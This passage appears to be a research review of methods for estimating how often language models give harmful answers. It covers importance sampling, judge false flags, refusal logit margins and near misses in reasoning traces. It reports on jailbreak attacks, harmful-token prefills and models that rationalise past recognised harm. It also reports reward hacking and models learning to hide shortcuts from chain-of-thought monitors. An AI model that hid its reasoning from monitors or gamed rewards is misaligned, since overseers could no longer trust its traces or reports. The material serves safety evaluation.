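Importance sampling can give a badly wrong estimate when there are several routes to a harmful answer. Suppose the original model has two, each with a probability of one in 20,000. The less safe version takes the first route 20 percent of the time but the second only one time in 10,000. In most runs of 500 draws, the second route never appears, and the estimate is about half the true value. In about one run in twenty it appears, with a weight so large that the estimate jumps to roughly ten times the true value. The average over many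 runs is correct, but a tester who does only one run will probably get an estimate that is too low, with no sign that a route is missing.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. Their method trains the altered version of the model to produce the rare event more often, while penalising it for drifting too far from the original. Unlike the method of Angell and colleagues, it doesn't need starting examples of the event, which is useful when the event is so rare that nobody has seen one.

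Yang and colleagues estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For some of the rarest events, their method needed over 800 times less computing than ordinary sampling, even including training. The events were mostly appearances of a particular token in text from two small models, a setting the researchers chose because they could calculate reliable reference values. It is still unknown whether the method would reduce computing as much for harmful answers, which take many forms and need a judge to recognise them.

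Yang and colleagues also explain why squared relative error, a common measure of accuracy, is misleading here. It assigns a penalty of 9,801 to an estimate that is 100 times too high, but only 1 to an estimate of zero. A method that nearly always returns a number far too low can therefore look accurate until one of its rare overestimates turns up. Yang and colleagues instead count the factors of ten between the estimate and the true value, and treat an estimate of zero as a complete failure.

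Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, address estimates of zero in a related problem, where the input varies at random and the model always picks its top-scoring token. Their scoring rule gives a zero estimate a large but finite penalty and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimating a risk than overestimating it. Their own estimator often scored best when both errors were penalized about equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate could score best when underestimates were penalized much more. A developer deciding whether to release a model may prefer overestimates, within reason.

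Another approach starts from an existing response and changes it step by step. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) cut a response short, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result using a rule that favours unusual text. They then correct for that preference. They tested the method on a small model that writes children's stories, looking for stories that were unusually hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tried it on their own token events, it found none rarer than about one in 100,000.

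The newest of these methods samples only from the original model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a technique from molecular simulation. The model starts many responses at once and pauses at set points, where the software groups similar partial responses, drops some from crowded groups and copies some from sparse ones.

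Suppose there are 100 partial responses, each representing 1 percent of the total probability, and two of them seem to be heading towards a harmful answer. The software makes 50 copies from those two and keeps 50 from the rest. The first 50 together still represent 2 percent of the probability, so each represents 0.04 percent. If five of them end in a harmful answer and nothing else does, the estimate is 0.2 percent. The estimate is correct on average however the software groups the responses, but bad groups make it much less precise.

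Liu and colleagues compared their method with that of Angell and colleagues on StrongREJECT requests to Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 samples and five runs for each method. The table shows how far the average estimate was from a reference value based on 10,000 ordinary responses.

| Type of request | Reference probability | Error, Angell and colleagues' method | Error, Liu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
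| Disinformation | 2.59% | 30.9% | 13.9% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 43.8% | 15.8% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 128.8% | 25.6% |

The model answers the first two requests too often for the method to show much benefit over ordinary sampling. With 1,024 ordinary responses, the standard error for the disinformation request would be about 0.5 percentage points, almost the same as the spread Liu and colleagues report for their method. The benefit is clearer for the illegal-goods request, where the spread was less than half of what ordinary sampling would give.

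A more distinctive advantage of the new method is that its old samples remain useful when the definition of harm changes. In a test with toxic stories, Liu and colleagues lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic and reused the samples they already had. The error from Angell and colleagues' method grew from 3 to 58 percent, because it had concentrated on stories that met the original definition. The best versions of the new method kept their error within a few percent. A developer that decides to count partial answers as harmful could reuse old samples in the same way.

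### When false flags outnumber harmful answers

None of these estimators can correct a judge's mistakes, and when harmful answers are rare, even a very accurate judge can produce mostly false flags. Suppose a model's true compliance probability is one in 10,000, and the judge catches every harmful answer but wrongly flags one refusal in 1,000. In a million responses, the judge would flag about 100 harmful answers and about 1,000 refusals, so about 91% of its flags would be false.

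| | Responses | Flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 100 | 100 |
| Refusals | 999,900 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,100 |

Only about one flag in eleven is real, and the measured rate is eleven times the true one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the general relationship, which in this setting becomes

$$m = r\,p + f\,(1 - p)$$

where $m$ is the share of responses the judge flags, $r$ is the share of harmful answers it catches, and $f$ is the share of other responses it flags by mistake. If the judge in the example missed a tenth of the harmful answers, the measured rate would hardly change. At such low rates, false flags do far more damage to the estimate than missed answers.

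The social media company Pinterest has the same problem when it measures how often users see content that breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that if 0.1 percent of views are violations and the judge wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest, about half the flags are false. They therefore distrust any sudden rise in the measured rate until experts have checked the flags that affect it most.

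A tester who knows the judge's error rates can solve the equation for the true probability:

$$p = \frac{m - f}{r - f}$$

This correction dates from 1978 and is named after its inventors, Rogan and Gladen. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval to the corrected estimate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the pass mark instead of the measured rate. If a developer uses the judge from the example and will accept one harmful answer in 10,000, the model should pass when the judge flags no more than about 11 responses in 10,000.

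Both approaches require knowing $f$, the judge's false-flag rate, very accurately. In the example, the judge flags 0.11 percent of responses. If $f$ is 0.10 percent, the corrected compliance probability is one in 10,000. If $f$ is 0.11 percent, the corrected probability is zero, and if $f$ is 0.09 percent, it is two in 10,000. Measuring $f$ to within about 10 percent of its value would take about 100 false flags, and therefore about 100,000 reliably labeled refusals.

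The correction can't help if the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for customer-transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of the defects and, in one set of conversations, reported none. Missed answers also raise the upper bounds for runs of refusals. After 300 responses with no flags, the bound is 1 percent with a perfect judge but 5 percent with a judge that catches one harmful answer in five.

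False flags can distort estimates especially badly in importance sampling. In the earlier example with 500 draws, each real harmful answer had a weight of 0.001. The original model refuses slightly more often than the less safe version, so an ordinary refusal would have a weight of about 1.1. If the judge wrongly flags one such refusal, the error adds 0.0022 to the estimate, which is 22 times the true value.

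For rare answers, the most dependable remedy is for people to read every flagged response, which in the example means 1,100 responses instead of a million. A second judge model could shorten the list, but it may wrongly flag some of the same responses. Reading the flagged responses won't reveal the harmful answers that the judge missed. To estimate what share it misses, a tester can give the judge responses that people have already labelled as harmful and count how many it catches. The less safe version of the model is a convenient source of these responses, although its harmful answers may be more blatant than the original model's, and so easier to catch.

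## What token probabilities show about a refusal

Resampling a request thousands of times takes a lot of compute, and it doesn't use the scores the model has already computed for the tokens it didn't write. If the developer keeps those scores, they can tell from a single refusal how likely the model was to write the words that would have opened an answer.

The simplest check uses only the first token. In a demonstration with Llama 3 8B, *SDialog* (2025), a toolkit for building and studying dialogue systems, found that "I" had an average probability of 0.95 as the first token after harmful requests. After harmless requests, the most likely first token was "Here", at 0.26. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found that "I" opened most of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals and almost none of its answers. For Qwen3-8B, the check also had to include "As", because the model often began refusals with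 "As a language model". *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) describes an earlier method that adds up the first-token probabilities of a list of refusal words, so the model doesn't have to write a response.

Some of the leftover probability belongs to refusals that start differently, so it should not all be read as the probability of compliance. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, took requests that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding and sampled new responses at temperature 2. Within four tokens, 43 percent of the samples had diverged from the wording of the greedy refusal, yet about 93 percent were still refusals.

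The probability of a single phrase is also a fairly weak signal for detecting refusals. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used the log-probability of "I can't" to separate refusals by Llama-3.2-3B from answers. The phrase accounted for about 88 percent of the model's refusals, but the AUC was only 0.764. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen refusal scores higher than a randomly chosen answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

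### Following the margin step by step

A refusal margin can also compare answering words with refusing words at every step of a response. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, do this with a method they call Temporal Logit Observability. They use a list of 21 answering entries, such as "Sure", "Here's" and "Step 1", and a list of 26 refusing entries, such as "I can't", "Sorry" and "illegal". After splitting the entries into tokens, they compute the Logit-Margin Score:

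$$S_t = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{v \in A_t} z_t(v) \;-\; \frac{1}{10}\sum_{v \in R_t} z_t(v)$$

Here $z_t(v)$ is the logit of token $v$ just before the model writes token $t$. $A_t$ holds the ten tokens from the answering list with the highest logits at that step, and $R_t$ holds the ten from the refusing list. A positive score means that the answering tokens have higher logits overall.

Suppose a model turns down the request for a fraudulent bank email with "That email would be illegal". The scores below are invented.

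| Step | Token written | Average logit, answering words | Average logit, refusing words | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | That | 6.0 | 4.0 | +2.0 |
| 2 | email | 4.5 | 4.0 | +0.5 |
| 3 | would | 3.0 | 4.5 | −1.5 |
| 4 | be | 2.5 | 5.5 | −3.0 |
| 5 | illegal | 2.0 | 4.5 | −2.5 |

The text shows no hesitation, but the answering words were more probable than the refusing words for two steps before this switched. The average margin is −0.9. Park and colleagues call it a sign reversal when the margin is positive before the model has written anything but negative on average over the response.

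The paper measures the margin in four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. Testing three known methods of getting around refusals with 60 harmful requests on each model gave 720 responses, all generated with greedy decoding. A judge model labelled 285 responses harmful and the other 435 failed attacks. The reversal appeared in 40.0 percent of the failed attacks and 7.7 percent of the successful ones.

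The average margin over the first five tokens separated successful from failed attacks with an AUC of 0.771. The crossing time, which is the number of steps before refusing words first became the more likely ones, scored 0.784, and a search for refusal keywords scored 0.748. The uncertainty ranges overlap. These figures pool twelve combinations of model and attack with very different success rates. When Park and colleagues computed the AUC within each combination and averaged the results, the five-token margin scored 0.717, the crossing time 0.679 and the keyword search 0.702. The margin is therefore about as accurate as a keyword search, but it can be computed from only five tokens. In one combination involving Qwen, the margin was barely better than chance.

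Park and colleagues also used the crossing time to decide whether to stop a response. If refusing words have not led at any of the first five steps, the software stops the response and replaces it with a standard refusal. This cut the share of harmful answers from 39.6 to 13.1 percent, but it stopped none of the harmful answers from one of the three attack methods.

The rule halted 46.0 percent of answers to harmless requests written in the same format as the attacks, but no answers to plain harmless requests. A stricter version, which also requires a low margin before the first token, reduced those false halts to 12.6 percent but caught fewer harmful answers.

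If the rule worked as described, its perfect record on plain requests implies that refusing words led at least once in the first five steps of every harmless answer. A negative margin therefore doesn't show that the model is refusing.

### Is a reversal a near miss?

A reversal is a natural candidate for a near miss by process, because the model seems to lean towards answering and then declines. A developer could check a single response for one, without resampling. But the gap between 40.0 and 7.7 percent is weaker evidence than it looks.

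Only 22 of the 285 harmful answers had a negative average margin, and all 22 had started positive. Of the 219 failed attacks with a negative average, 174 (about four in five) had started positive. Among responses with a negative average, then, an early lean towards answering was no rarer in harmful answers than in failed attacks. The gap arises because failed attacks had a negative average far more often, which is unsurprising given how many refusing words refusals contain. Some failed attacks may not have been refusals, since the judge only had to find them not harmful.

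A positive starting score may not even mean that the model was likely to answer. Suppose one refusing word has a logit of 12, the other nine have logits of 3, and all ten answering words have logits of 5. The margin is

$$5 - \frac{12 + 9 \times 3}{10} = +1.1$$

But at temperature 1, the top refusing word is about 110 times as likely as all ten answering words combined. Many refusals begin with a single dominant word, which averaging hides. This may help explain why Mistral's average starting margin was +4.51 under an attack that succeeded only 5 percent of the time.

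The choice of words in the lists also moves the margin's zero point. In a check on 60 Llama responses, the average starting margin was +1.55 with the original lists, −0.43 with extra refusing words and −2.61 with only five entries in total. The AUC hardly changed, because it depends only on how the responses rank against each other. A count of reversals depends on the margin's sign, so it could change a lot even if the model's behaviour stayed the same.

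The decisive test would be to resample the refusals that showed a reversal, along with similar refusals that didn't, and compare how often each group produced a harmful answer. Park and colleagues did not do this. They drew repeated samples from Llama in a side experiment, but only to check whether the measurements were stable. The crossing time was very consistent across samples for the same request. If reversals are equally consistent, they may reflect the request more than how close one particular response came to being harmful.

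Howard and colleagues' results come closer to such a test, though the sign they used is cruder. In seven models, they identified refusals whose opening didn't match a list of standard refusal phrases. When they resampled those requests at temperature 2, between 21 and 40 percent of the new responses were not refusals, depending on the model. For all refused requests, the average was at most about 8 percent. An unusual opening therefore seems to mark a less stable refusal. This doesn't show that a harmful answer was close, since some of the requests were harmless and a response can avoid refusing without giving dangerous help. Temperature 2 is also well above what most products use.

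### Why the first few tokens matter so much

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' token probabilities at each position in a response, before and after safety training. It found that the training changed the probabilities of the first few tokens much more than those of later tokens. Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1 percent of 330 harmful requests.

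Opening with a refusal made even a model without safety training look fairly safe. Llama-2-7B without that training gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests, but to only 2.1 percent when its response had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". Conversely, once the first few tokens of a harmful answer were in place, the safety-trained models continued it more than half the time.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain how training produces this pattern. Standard fine-tuning pushes up the logit of each token in an example in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If "I" has a probability of 0.01 as the first token, the push is 0.99. After "I cannot help with", the model may already give the next word a probability of 0.9, so the push is only 0.1. Lyu and colleagues measured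 less extreme probabilities, around 0.5 for later tokens, so the real difference in push is smaller than in this example.

Early margins are more informative than late ones. By the twentieth token of a refusal, a strongly negative margin may show only that the model is finishing the sentence it began, which a model without safety training would also do.

Later models still have the problem to some extent. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) reports that refusal rates for several models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, fell from nearly 100 percent to below 10 percent when the response already contained 25 tokens of a harmful answer. Claude Sonnet 4's rate fell later, but was below 25 percent at 100 tokens. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training models to refuse later in a response had only delayed the failure. Lyu and colleagues likewise argue that longer-lasting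 refusals are not enough, and that models need practice in abandoning a harmful course wherever it begins.

Two training methods from late 2026 do change where the effect occurs. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains a model to reason about safety, and the difference from the original model stays high through the later tokens of responses to harmful requests. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess a request before it decides, and the difference peaks around that decision. Five tokens from the start of the response would be the wrong place to look for a near miss in such a model.

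### Where the margin fails

Margins from different studies can't be compared directly. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) uses eight refusing and eight answering tokens, and combines their scores with log-sum-exp, a formula in which the highest-scoring tokens dominate. For the invented logits above, that formula would put the refusing tokens well ahead, while Park and colleagues' average puts them behind. Both lists are in English, so a developer would need new ones for other languages. A margin based on opening words would also miss what happened in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, where models given multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects committed to an answer letter.

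*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) avoids word lists by comparing two complete responses to a request $x$:

$$m = \log p(\text{refusal} \mid x) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid x)$$

Here a positive value favours the refusal. The study applied it to harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. For a harmful request, the developer would first need a harmful answer to score. Length would also distort the result. If every token had a probability of 0.5, a 10-token refusal would score 62 points higher than a 100-token answer because it is shorter.

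Even with the same lists and formula, raw scores can't be compared across models. In Park and colleagues' data, Qwen had an average starting margin of 11.97 under an attack that succeeded 40 percent of the time, while Llama had 4.43 under one that succeeded 55 percent of the time. They therefore rescale each group of successful attacks against two reference averages:

$$\text{relative position} = \frac{M_{\text{success}} - M_{\text{harmful}}}{M_{\text{harmless}} - M_{\text{harmful}}}$$

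The three values of $M$ are the average margins for successful attacks, for all harmful requests, and for harmless requests in the same format. A result of 0 means the average for successful attacks equals the average for all harmful requests, and 1 means it equals the average for harmless ones. The formula compares group averages, so it doesn't give a threshold for calling a single refusal a near miss.

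Outsiders often can't compute the margin because some companies show customers only the few most likely tokens at each step, perhaps twenty. When Park and colleagues simulated that limit on Llama, only about 2 to 3 percent of the tokens on either list appeared among the top twenty. The resulting margin had the same sign as the full calculation 52 to 58 percent of the time, barely better than chance. A developer has all the scores and would need to store only about a hundred of them per step.

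Reasoning models are a harder problem because their first token opens a reasoning trace. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, sampled many responses to harmful requests from two small reasoning models and found that most began with words such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model went on to refuse. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, used the first word of the trace to predict the final outcome in four open reasoning models and got an AUC between 0.50 and 0.60, although the model's activations at the same point predicted the outcome well. They tested only the word the model produced, so the scores of the other possible words might be somewhat more predictive.

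A developer could instead measure the margin where the final answer begins. But for GPT-OSS-20B, Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the outcome was almost fixed once the trace was written, so any sign of a near miss would have to appear in the trace.

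## What reasoning traces and self-predictions show

A reasoning trace may show a model planning a harmful answer before it refuses, but the plan alone doesn't show how likely the model was to carry it out. A tester can estimate this likelihood by cutting the trace after each sentence and having the model write many new endings from each cut. The share of endings with a harmful answer estimates the compliance probability at that point.

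Suppose a reasoning model refuses to write the fraudulent bank email, and a tester generates 100 new endings from each point in its trace. The sentences and counts below are invented.

| Last sentence kept | Harmful endings out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None (the request only) | 5 |
| "The user wants an email that looks like it comes from a bank." | 7 |
| "The subject line could mention a locked account." | 40 |
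| "But this would trick people into giving away their details." | 4 |
| "I should decline." | 0 |

Once the trace mentioned a subject line, the model was about 40 percent likely to write the email, so the refusal was a near miss by process. The tester should sample new endings from that point before recording the figure, because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high.

Small samples can also hide a near miss. If all ten endings from a cut are refusals, the probability of compliance could still be as high as 26 percent. With 100 refusals, the upper bound falls to 3 percent. *Thought Branches* (2025) used 100 endings per sentence to study when models resort to blackmail in a test scenario. Doing the same for a 50-sentence trace takes 5,000 responses, so it makes sense to start with a few widely spaced cuts and add more wherever the compliance rate jumps.

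### How much depends on the trace

Yamaguchi and colleagues measured how much of the variation in outcomes comes from the choice of trace, using their five traces per request and five answers per trace, or up to 25 answers per request. For this test they added 500 borderline requests to the original 1,946 because some models refused so much of the main set. A judge that couldn't see the trace scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

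They then compared two standard deviations, one for all the answers to a request and one for answers that also shared a trace. Suppose a model writes two traces for a request. Every answer after trace A scores 0 and every answer after trace B scores 1. Within each trace the standard deviation is 0, but for all the answers together it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(0-0.5)^2 + (1-0.5)^2}{2}} = 0.5$$

In this example, the trace explains all the variation. If each trace instead led to a mixture of refusals and answers, the two standard deviations would be similar.

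| Model | Average standard deviation, same request | Same request and same trace | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 | 93% |

Fixing the trace removed nearly all the variation in GPT-OSS-20B, but only half or less in the other models. Part of the reduction may come from group size, since a rare outcome that appears among 25 answers will often be absent from a group of five. If a model had a 5 percent chance of complying regardless of its trace, the average standard deviation would still be over 40 percent lower in groups of five than in groups of 25.

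Individual requests give clearer evidence. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote five traces for a request about identity theft, and Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled ten answers from each. Three of the traces led to a refusal every time and the other two led to full compliance every time, a split too clean to be explained by having only ten answers per trace.

### Where the decision forms

Yamaguchi and colleagues picked 32 requests with this kind of split for each of two models, cut the traces after every sentence and sampled ten new endings from each cut. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a distilled model that learned to reason by imitating a larger model's traces, the outcome was often settled after one sentence.

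Opening sentences with almost the same meaning could lead to opposite outcomes. When the trace for the identity theft request began by describing someone asking the question, all 15 new endings were refusals. When it began as if the model were working out the question for itself, the average score was 0.98. The same two openings gave average scores of 0.13 and 1.00 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the same larger model. But the wording did not reliably predict the outcome across requests. For a request about stealing personal information, four openings of the "working it out" kind had average scores from 0.32 to 0.98.

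A reviewer could easily overlook a near miss of this kind, because the point at which the model might have complied came before it wrote anything. The trace would read as a refusal from start to finish, and only resampling from the request would reveal the near miss.

In GPT-OSS-20B the decision formed gradually over the trace. This may be because OpenAI trained the model to reason about written safety policies, but it is also more than twice the size of the distilled model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training. The requests differed too. The published examples for GPT-OSS-20B include a social media post against surrogacy and a question about phrases that might unintentionally trigger thoughts of self-harm. Refusals of such requests may be overcautious rather than near misses, and the model might decide differently when a request is plainly dangerous.

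### Unsafe reasoning before a safe answer

Resampling every trace takes a lot of compute, so a developer might instead have a judge model check traces for harmful material. *Beyond Safe Answers* (Yun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) did this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, using GPT-4o to label the trace and the answer separately. The results for the StrongREJECT requests were as follows.

| | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
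|---|---|---|
| **Safe trace** | 21.4% | 1.3% |
| **Unsafe trace** | 25.2% | 52.1% |

An unsafe answer followed 67 percent of the unsafe traces and 6 percent of the safe ones, so the trace's label helps predict whether the answer will be unsafe. Defining a near miss as any safe answer that follows an unsafe trace would still work poorly, because more than half of this model's safe answers fit that description and a log of them all would be very long. On a second set of harmful requests, 15.0 percent of responses combined an unsafe trace with a safe answer. These rates may be unusually high, since Yamaguchi and colleagues found no documented safety training for this model.

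Judges also make more mistakes on traces than on answers. Yun and colleagues had five people label 100 responses from a similar model, then compared their labels with those of six automatic judges. GPT-4o judged 90 percent of the answers and 85 percent of the traces correctly. The judge from HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, was correct on 87 percent of the answers but only 63 percent of the traces.

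*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap among 18 safety filters, most of which did worst on traces. The best filter for traces scored 84.3 percent on F1, which penalises both missed harm and false flags. When it had to quote the passage that justified its label, it scored only 14.9 percent for matching the right words. A developer who wants to resample from the most harmful line of a trace would therefore need a better way to find that line.

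The data can't show how often refusals follow harmful reasoning in ordinary use. Of 5,000 responses, 46 percent had an unsafe trace and 45 percent an unsafe answer, but these totals don't show how often the trace and answer in the same response had different labels. Two of the four models were also versions edited to suppress refusals, and 43 percent of the prompts were harmless.

### Leakage, wavering and neutral analysis

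A trace can contain harmful material even when the model wasn't close to answering. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-8B's trace gives detailed ways to evade drug detection, and the model then refuses. If the model also refuses in every resampled ending, the case should be classed as leakage of harmful content rather than a near miss.

A model wavers if, at some point in the trace, it had a substantial chance of answering. The trace may still contain nothing dangerous, as in the bank email example, where the only sign of wavering is a remark about a subject line. Detecting wavering requires resampling, because a sentence that looks like hesitation may have no effect on the outcome.

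A model may also need to describe a harmful request in order to assess it. Writing "The user may want this for fraud" is neutral analysis, and so is explaining why a chemical is dangerous, as long as the explanation gives no usable detail.

*HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed set of 16 labels for individual sentences. Some mark harmful steps, such as splitting a dangerous task into stages. Others mark caution, such as noting a risk, or neutral steps, such as considering the user's intent without reaching a conclusion. People labelled 691 sentences, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used examples from these to label the full set of 56,931. About 69 percent of the sentences were labelled harmful, but this doesn't show how common such sentences are in general, because the dataset includes only traces that an earlier project had found harmful or partly harmful.

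The labels depend partly on what happens later. Kakkar and colleagues count "this activity is illegal" as acknowledging a risk if a refusal follows, but as "performative safety" if the model goes on to help. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a similar rule, counting a sentence as safety-aware only if it identifies the harm and gives it as a reason not to help. Both rules are sensible for describing a finished trace, but labels that depend on the outcome can't be used to test fairly whether traces predict it. For that test, the judge should see only the text up to and including the sentence it is labelling.

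### When a model recognises harm and answers anyway

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, studied the reverse case. They gave several reasoning models 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection that includes disguised harmful requests, and checked whether each trace identified a risk. For nearly 80 percent of the harmful answers they analysed, the trace had identified the harm but the model answered anyway. For DeepSeek-R1 the figure was 93.7 percent.

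In DeepSeek-R1, 57 percent of these overrides came from treating a warning as enough to make a harmful answer acceptable. Another 41 percent came from imagining a harmless motive, such as a student's curiosity, and about 2 percent from faulty logic. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes the same kind of rationalisation in models after further training on harmless reasoning tasks.

Recognising harm can make a model less likely to give a harmful answer, even if most of its harmful answers follow recognition. Suppose a model recognises the harm in 900 of 1,000 requests and answers 80 of them, and misses it in the other 100 and answers 20. Then 80 percent of its harmful answers follow recognition, yet recognition cuts the rate of harmful answers from 20 to about 9 percent. Measuring how much recognition helps therefore requires counting the refusals as well as the harmful answers. Mao and colleagues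 do show that a model can still go on to answer after writing a sentence such as "this request is harmful", so a tester who stops resampling there could miss the point where the model came closest to answering.

### Whether the trace reflects the decision

A trace can affect a decision without explaining it. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiment, the opening sentences changed the outcome but contained no reason for the change. A trace can also omit what influenced the model, or justify a choice the model had already made.

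Traces can still be useful evidence. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, GPT-4o read the traces of coding agents built on o3-mini, a stronger model, to catch reward hacking, which is taking a shortcut to a high score instead of doing the task properly. Reading the traces could be far more effective than watching the agents' actions and outputs alone. This may not carry over to refusals, because a shortcut in code may take some planning, while a refusal can depend on a single word.

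Training can also weaken the link between what a model writes and what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates the effect of direct training pressure on a model's written reasoning. Over one training run, terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

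Anyone who counted only the mentions would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run after the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, and it concerns shortcuts rather than refusals. But the same thing could plausibly happen with near misses. If a developer penalised traces for considering a harmful answer, the model might learn to leave that consideration out of its traces while remaining just as likely to give the answer. This risk also affects how developers should use logged cases in training.

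### Training for more informative traces

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried to strengthen the link instead. Their method rewards a model for writing traces that help predict its output. For a request $x$, the model writes several traces $z_1, \ldots, z_n$, each followed by an output. The reward for trace $i$ and its output $o_i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\,\log\frac{p(o_i \mid x, z_i)}{\bar{p}_i}$$

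where $L_i$ is the length of the output in tokens and $\bar{p}_i$ is the output's average probability over all the traces. Suppose a refusal has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after the only other trace. The average is 0.5, so the logarithm is $\log(0.9/0.5)$, or about 0.59. If the refusal were equally likely after both traces, the reward would be zero.

A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code, for example by starting every trace that leads to a refusal with "Okay" and every other trace with "Alright". To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues penalise shifts in the outputs that tend to follow a given trace. They also concentrate the training on the least informative traces. The method does not use a monitor's verdicts, so it does not directly train the model to evade monitors.

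One test used a small coding model that had learned to hide its shortcuts. A monitor reading the model's traces caught 1.4 percent of the shortcuts before the new training and 37.4 percent afterwards, while its false alarm rate rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 percent. The model also took far fewer shortcuts after the training.

A second test is closer to near-miss refusals. Anwar and colleagues cut reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B short at various points and asked two monitors to predict whether the continuation would be safe. The table shows each monitor's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on safe continuations and its accuracy on unsafe ones. Guessing would score 50 percent.

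| Requests | GPT-4.1-nano, before → after | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, before → after | Unsafe continuations, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 60.5% → 70.2% | 63.8% → 74.6% | 25.7% → 19.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 64.1% → 67.4% | 68.1% → 73.4% | 31.1% → 22.4% |
| SORRY-Bench | 61.3% → 66.1% | 64.5% → 69.8% | 21.9% → 22.8% |

The training helped every time, but even the best result left about a quarter of predictions wrong. A probe of the model's activations did better than either monitor in every case. On two of the three sets, the model also became safer, so the new traces partly describe different behaviour. A developer couldn't assume that they show how close the original model had come to a harmful answer.

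Many traces may contain no clear decision point. Anwar and colleagues looked for stretches of reasoning that changed the probability of the model's final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Only 15 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's traces on ethical dilemmas had such a stretch before the training, and 18 percent did after it, a difference well within the margin of error. The traces also became nearly twice as long, so resampling them would take more compute. No one has yet shown that the method works on hidden reasoning that arises naturally in stronger models.

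### Asking a model whether it will refuse

Asking the model whether it will refuse takes far fewer resources. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* tested this with 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, from clearly safe to clearly harmful, each in three wordings. The model first predicted whether it would refuse and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the request in a new conversation that didn't include the prediction.

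The table shows how often the predictions were right. The middle columns cover requests that the model refused in some wordings but not in others.

| Model | All requests | Usually answered (20–40% refused) | Usually refused (60–80% refused) | Accuracy at confidence 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 98.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 66.0% | 69.1% | 89.8% |
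| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% | 76.3% |

Near the boundary, these figures are less impressive than they look. When a model refuses one or two of three wordings, always predicting its more common response is right 67 percent of the time. Only the Claude models clearly beat that rule. GPT-5.2 did about as well as the rule, while Llama matched it on requests that Llama usually refused but did clearly worse on those it usually answered.

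The study used only three wordings of each request, so a request's refusal rate could normally be 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent. That alone would explain why the study found almost no rates between 40 and 60 percent, so the gap is not evidence that evenly balanced requests are rare. The study also did not resample each wording, so its rates mix differences in wording with chance.

Llama's low score came mostly from predicting refusal too often. The study separates this bias from the ability to tell the two outcomes apart, using a measure called $d'$:

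$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

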